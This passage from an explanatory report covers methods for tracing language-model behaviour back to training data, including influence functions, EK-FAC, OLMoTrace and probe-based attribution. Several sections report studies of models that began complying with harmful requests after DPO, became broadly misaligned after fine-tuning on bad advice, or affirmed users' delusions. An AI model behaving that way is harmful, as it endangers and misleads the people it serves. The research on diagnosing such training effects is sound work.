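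Even with the checkpoints, the 76% can't be divided neatly between the stages. In the first history, leaving out the reward would lower support by 46 points, to 30%. Keeping the reward but starting from 10% support would lower it by 31 points, to 45%. Making both changes would lower it by 66 points, rather than the 77-point sum of the separate drops, because the reward multiplies the odds of support left by pretraining.

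### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

Let θ be the model's weights, L(θ) its average loss over N training examples and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on example z. At the end of training, the gradient of L should be zero. If z then counts for slightly more, by an amount ε, the weights must move by some Δθ to bring the gradient back to zero:

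H Δθ + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Let m(θ) be the quantity to explain, such as the probability of supporting the policy. Solving for Δθ and working out its effect on m gives the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts that push for the rest of the data, so the weights move further in directions that other examples hardly constrain. The first term converts the movement into a change in the answer. Setting ε to −1/N estimates the effect of removing z.

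For example, suppose a model with a single weight, θ, learns the share of supportive documents in a set of 100, of which 30 are supportive. The label z is 1 for supportive documents and 0 for the rest, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The trained weight is 0.30, H is 1 and each supportive document has an influence of 0.7. The formula predicts that removing one of them lowers the weight by 0.007, to 0.293, which matches the exact value of 29/99 to three decimal places.

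Adding up the estimates for all 30 supportive documents predicts that removing them would leave a weight of 0.09, but it would actually leave zero. Matlin and colleagues make the same point about real models, where the summed scores of individual documents don't equal the effect of the group. This matters for opinions because they probably rest on large groups of documents.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute for a language model. With 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The Hessian may not have an inverse, because a network's weights can often move in some directions without changing the loss. Researchers therefore add a small number to its diagonal, a step called damping, and approximate the inverse.

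EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian mainly from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 17 million entries each, compared with about 281 trillion in the layer's full part of the Hessian.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, tested EK-FAC on a language model with about 1.6 million weights. After about an hour of preparation, it scored 500 training examples in 4 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for a more exact method. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.61. The test compared two estimates, so it doesn't show how well either predicts the result of retraining.

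### Linking pretraining to the fine-tuned model

The formula assumes that the final weights minimise a loss that includes z. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption because it minimises a new loss on new data, which no longer includes the pretraining documents. One can still apply the formula to a pretraining document using the fine-tuned weights, but the derivation no longer justifies the result.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, connected the stages by treating fine-tuning as if it penalised movement away from the pretrained weights:

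θ_ft = argmin { L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖² }

The labels "pt" and "ft" stand for pretraining and fine-tuning, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Giving a pretraining document more weight moves θ_pt, which pulls θ_ft along with it. The influence becomes

I(z) = −α ∇m(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z, θ_pt)

where I inside the brackets is the identity matrix. The terms on the right give the change that the document would make to the pretrained weights. The factor α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ determines how much of that change survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the surviving share is α/(h + α). If the fine-tuning data don't constrain that direction at all, h is zero and the whole change survives. If h is nine times α, only a tenth does.

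Developers don't normally train with this penalty. It approximates ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights and usually ends near them. Chen and colleagues point out that if the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point and the pretraining data would have no influence. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, so the starting point matters, but long or intensive fine-tuning could still move the model too far from the pretrained weights for the approximation to work.

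Chen and colleagues checked their estimates of each pretraining example's influence by retraining small image classifiers without individual examples. In one test, a network learned to tell birds from frogs in pretraining, then learned eight other categories in fine-tuning. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.62 when fine-tuning left the shared layers fixed, but 0.40 when it changed them too, as fine-tuning a language model usually does. At 0.40, the estimates account for only 16% of the variation in actual effects. Tripling both the fine-tuning examples and the training steps cut the average size of the pretraining examples' estimated influence from 0.22 to 0.15.

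Bao and colleagues adapted the method to language models. In the two models they examined, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b, fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their original size. That supports the assumption that the weights stay close to their original values, though a small movement can change behaviour a lot, as when DPO made GPT-2 less toxic.

They then asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions, such as where someone was born, and ranked sentences by their estimated influence on the answer. With light damping, the two-stage formula found sentences stating the fact more often than the one-stage formula or a search for shared words did. With heavier damping, its advantage over the one-stage formula nearly disappeared. Bao and colleagues describe even the best results as far from perfect retrieval. The test also counts finding a sentence that states the fact as a success, even if the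 model didn't learn the fact from it.

In one example from Bao and colleagues, Dolly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest estimated influence on that answer says that they are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the nineteenth century. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly influenced. The method also scored only documents that a similarity search had already selected, so it could not find a source on an apparently unrelated subject.

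### Searching the training text

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for the model's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this for Ai2's open models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It can search the whole collection because the developers sorted every possible starting point in the text alphabetically, like the entries in a dictionary.

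The tool finds the longest passages of a response that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds per response. When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found web pages containing the same words. It also traced a step in a maths solution to a post-training example.

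Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching training document caused the model's output. Thousands of pages may give the date of the Space Needle, so removing the ten displayed would probably not change the model's answer. Post-training data make up only about 0.03% of the tokens, so if a common phrase appears in both web pages and a fine-tuning example, the ten randomly selected documents may well not include that example.

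Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 the true source often no longer ranked first, because each new name interrupted the match.

Opinions are even harder to trace, because the training data probably contain arguments on both sides. Even if the model's argument for a policy appears there almost word for word, finding it doesn't explain why the model gave that argument more often than the opposing ones.

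### When many documents teach the same thing

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repeating a fact across documents affects tracing. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, the tracing method EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%.

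Part of the problem is that these methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also gives those tokens less weight the better the model has learned them, which makes the fact harder to trace. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient is scaled by 1 − p, so at 99% confidence it is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor.

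Yu and colleagues removed that factor and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. These changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The changes also helped on a separate set of real facts, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With EK-FAC, the largest removal cut accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before the changes.

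So some of the difficulty comes from the methods, not the data. But each of these facts had a one-token answer, and the invented functions had unique names. A stance on immigration has neither, and the text that shaped it may never state it directly.

Deleting whole documents can also have little effect when the relevant text is scattered. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with 160 million weights in which deleting the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting small groups of tokens instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

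### Tracing changes made in post-training

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to remove suspect examples and train again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which began complying during DPO with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT. The researchers recorded how responses from the SFT and DPO versions differed in the model's internal activations, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way.

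Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%. These results are good evidence that the pairs helped cause the change. The experiments were possible only because Ai2 had published the data and both checkpoints.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence estimates to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

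The estimates therefore identified real differences between examples, but most of the misalignment remained after the examples estimated to contribute most were removed, so the rest were evidently enough to teach it. The most influential examples also varied from model to model, and a model's own ranking was generally a better guide to what to remove than another model's. An example's influence depends on what the model has already learned, so an example can't be permanently labelled as the source of a behaviour.

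*Concept Influence* (2026) tries to rely less on individual outputs by tracing a general concept, represented as a direction in the model's activations. This seems better suited to a broad view than tracing a single sentence, but a list of the most influential examples still only partly explains the view. In *Where do LLM values come from*, for example, an Olmo model began affirming users' delusions after DPO. The highest-scoring preference pair favoured compliance and the lowest-scoring favoured refusal, but the scores don't explain why the examples favouring compliance prevailed.

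Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model generates its own training answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small Qwen model and tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without specifying any behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. A method can therefore appear to find the cause of a behaviour when it has only found the steps that changed the model most.

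*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually reweighting or removing data. An estimate that nobody has checked by retraining is best treated as a hypothesis about which training data mattered.

### Order, borrowed answers and missing records

Standard influence functions also ignore the order of the training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that later data have more influence on a model. A document's contribution if the data were reshuffled can therefore differ from its contribution to the model the developer trained.

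The same example can help at one point in training and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Early on, an example about a dog helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made its predictions about sparrows worse. A single score for the dog example, calculated at the end of training, would not show this reversal.

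Fine-tuning data often come from other language models, which were shaped by their own training data. Twenty language models generated the responses in OLMo 2's preference data, and leaving out data from the four most problematic ones reduced the harmful compliance by 84%. This traces the behaviour to those models' answers, but not to what led them to answer that way. Finding that cause would require examining other developers' training data, which may be secret. Since models can pass on slight preferences through unrelated tasks, the answers used for fine-tuning need not mention the view.

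Developers could make tracing easier by tagging training data with its source. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model on tagged data so that it can later output the tags of the one or more sources behind an answer. But developers would have to add the tags before training, and a tag identifies only the source, not which sentence in it influenced the answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that public models with intermediate checkpoints, such as Pythia, have made it possible to study how behaviour forms during training. Most developers publish neither their training data nor such checkpoints, so outsiders who find 76% support for a policy in one of their models can't tell whether the model was in favour, divided or mostly opposed after pretraining.
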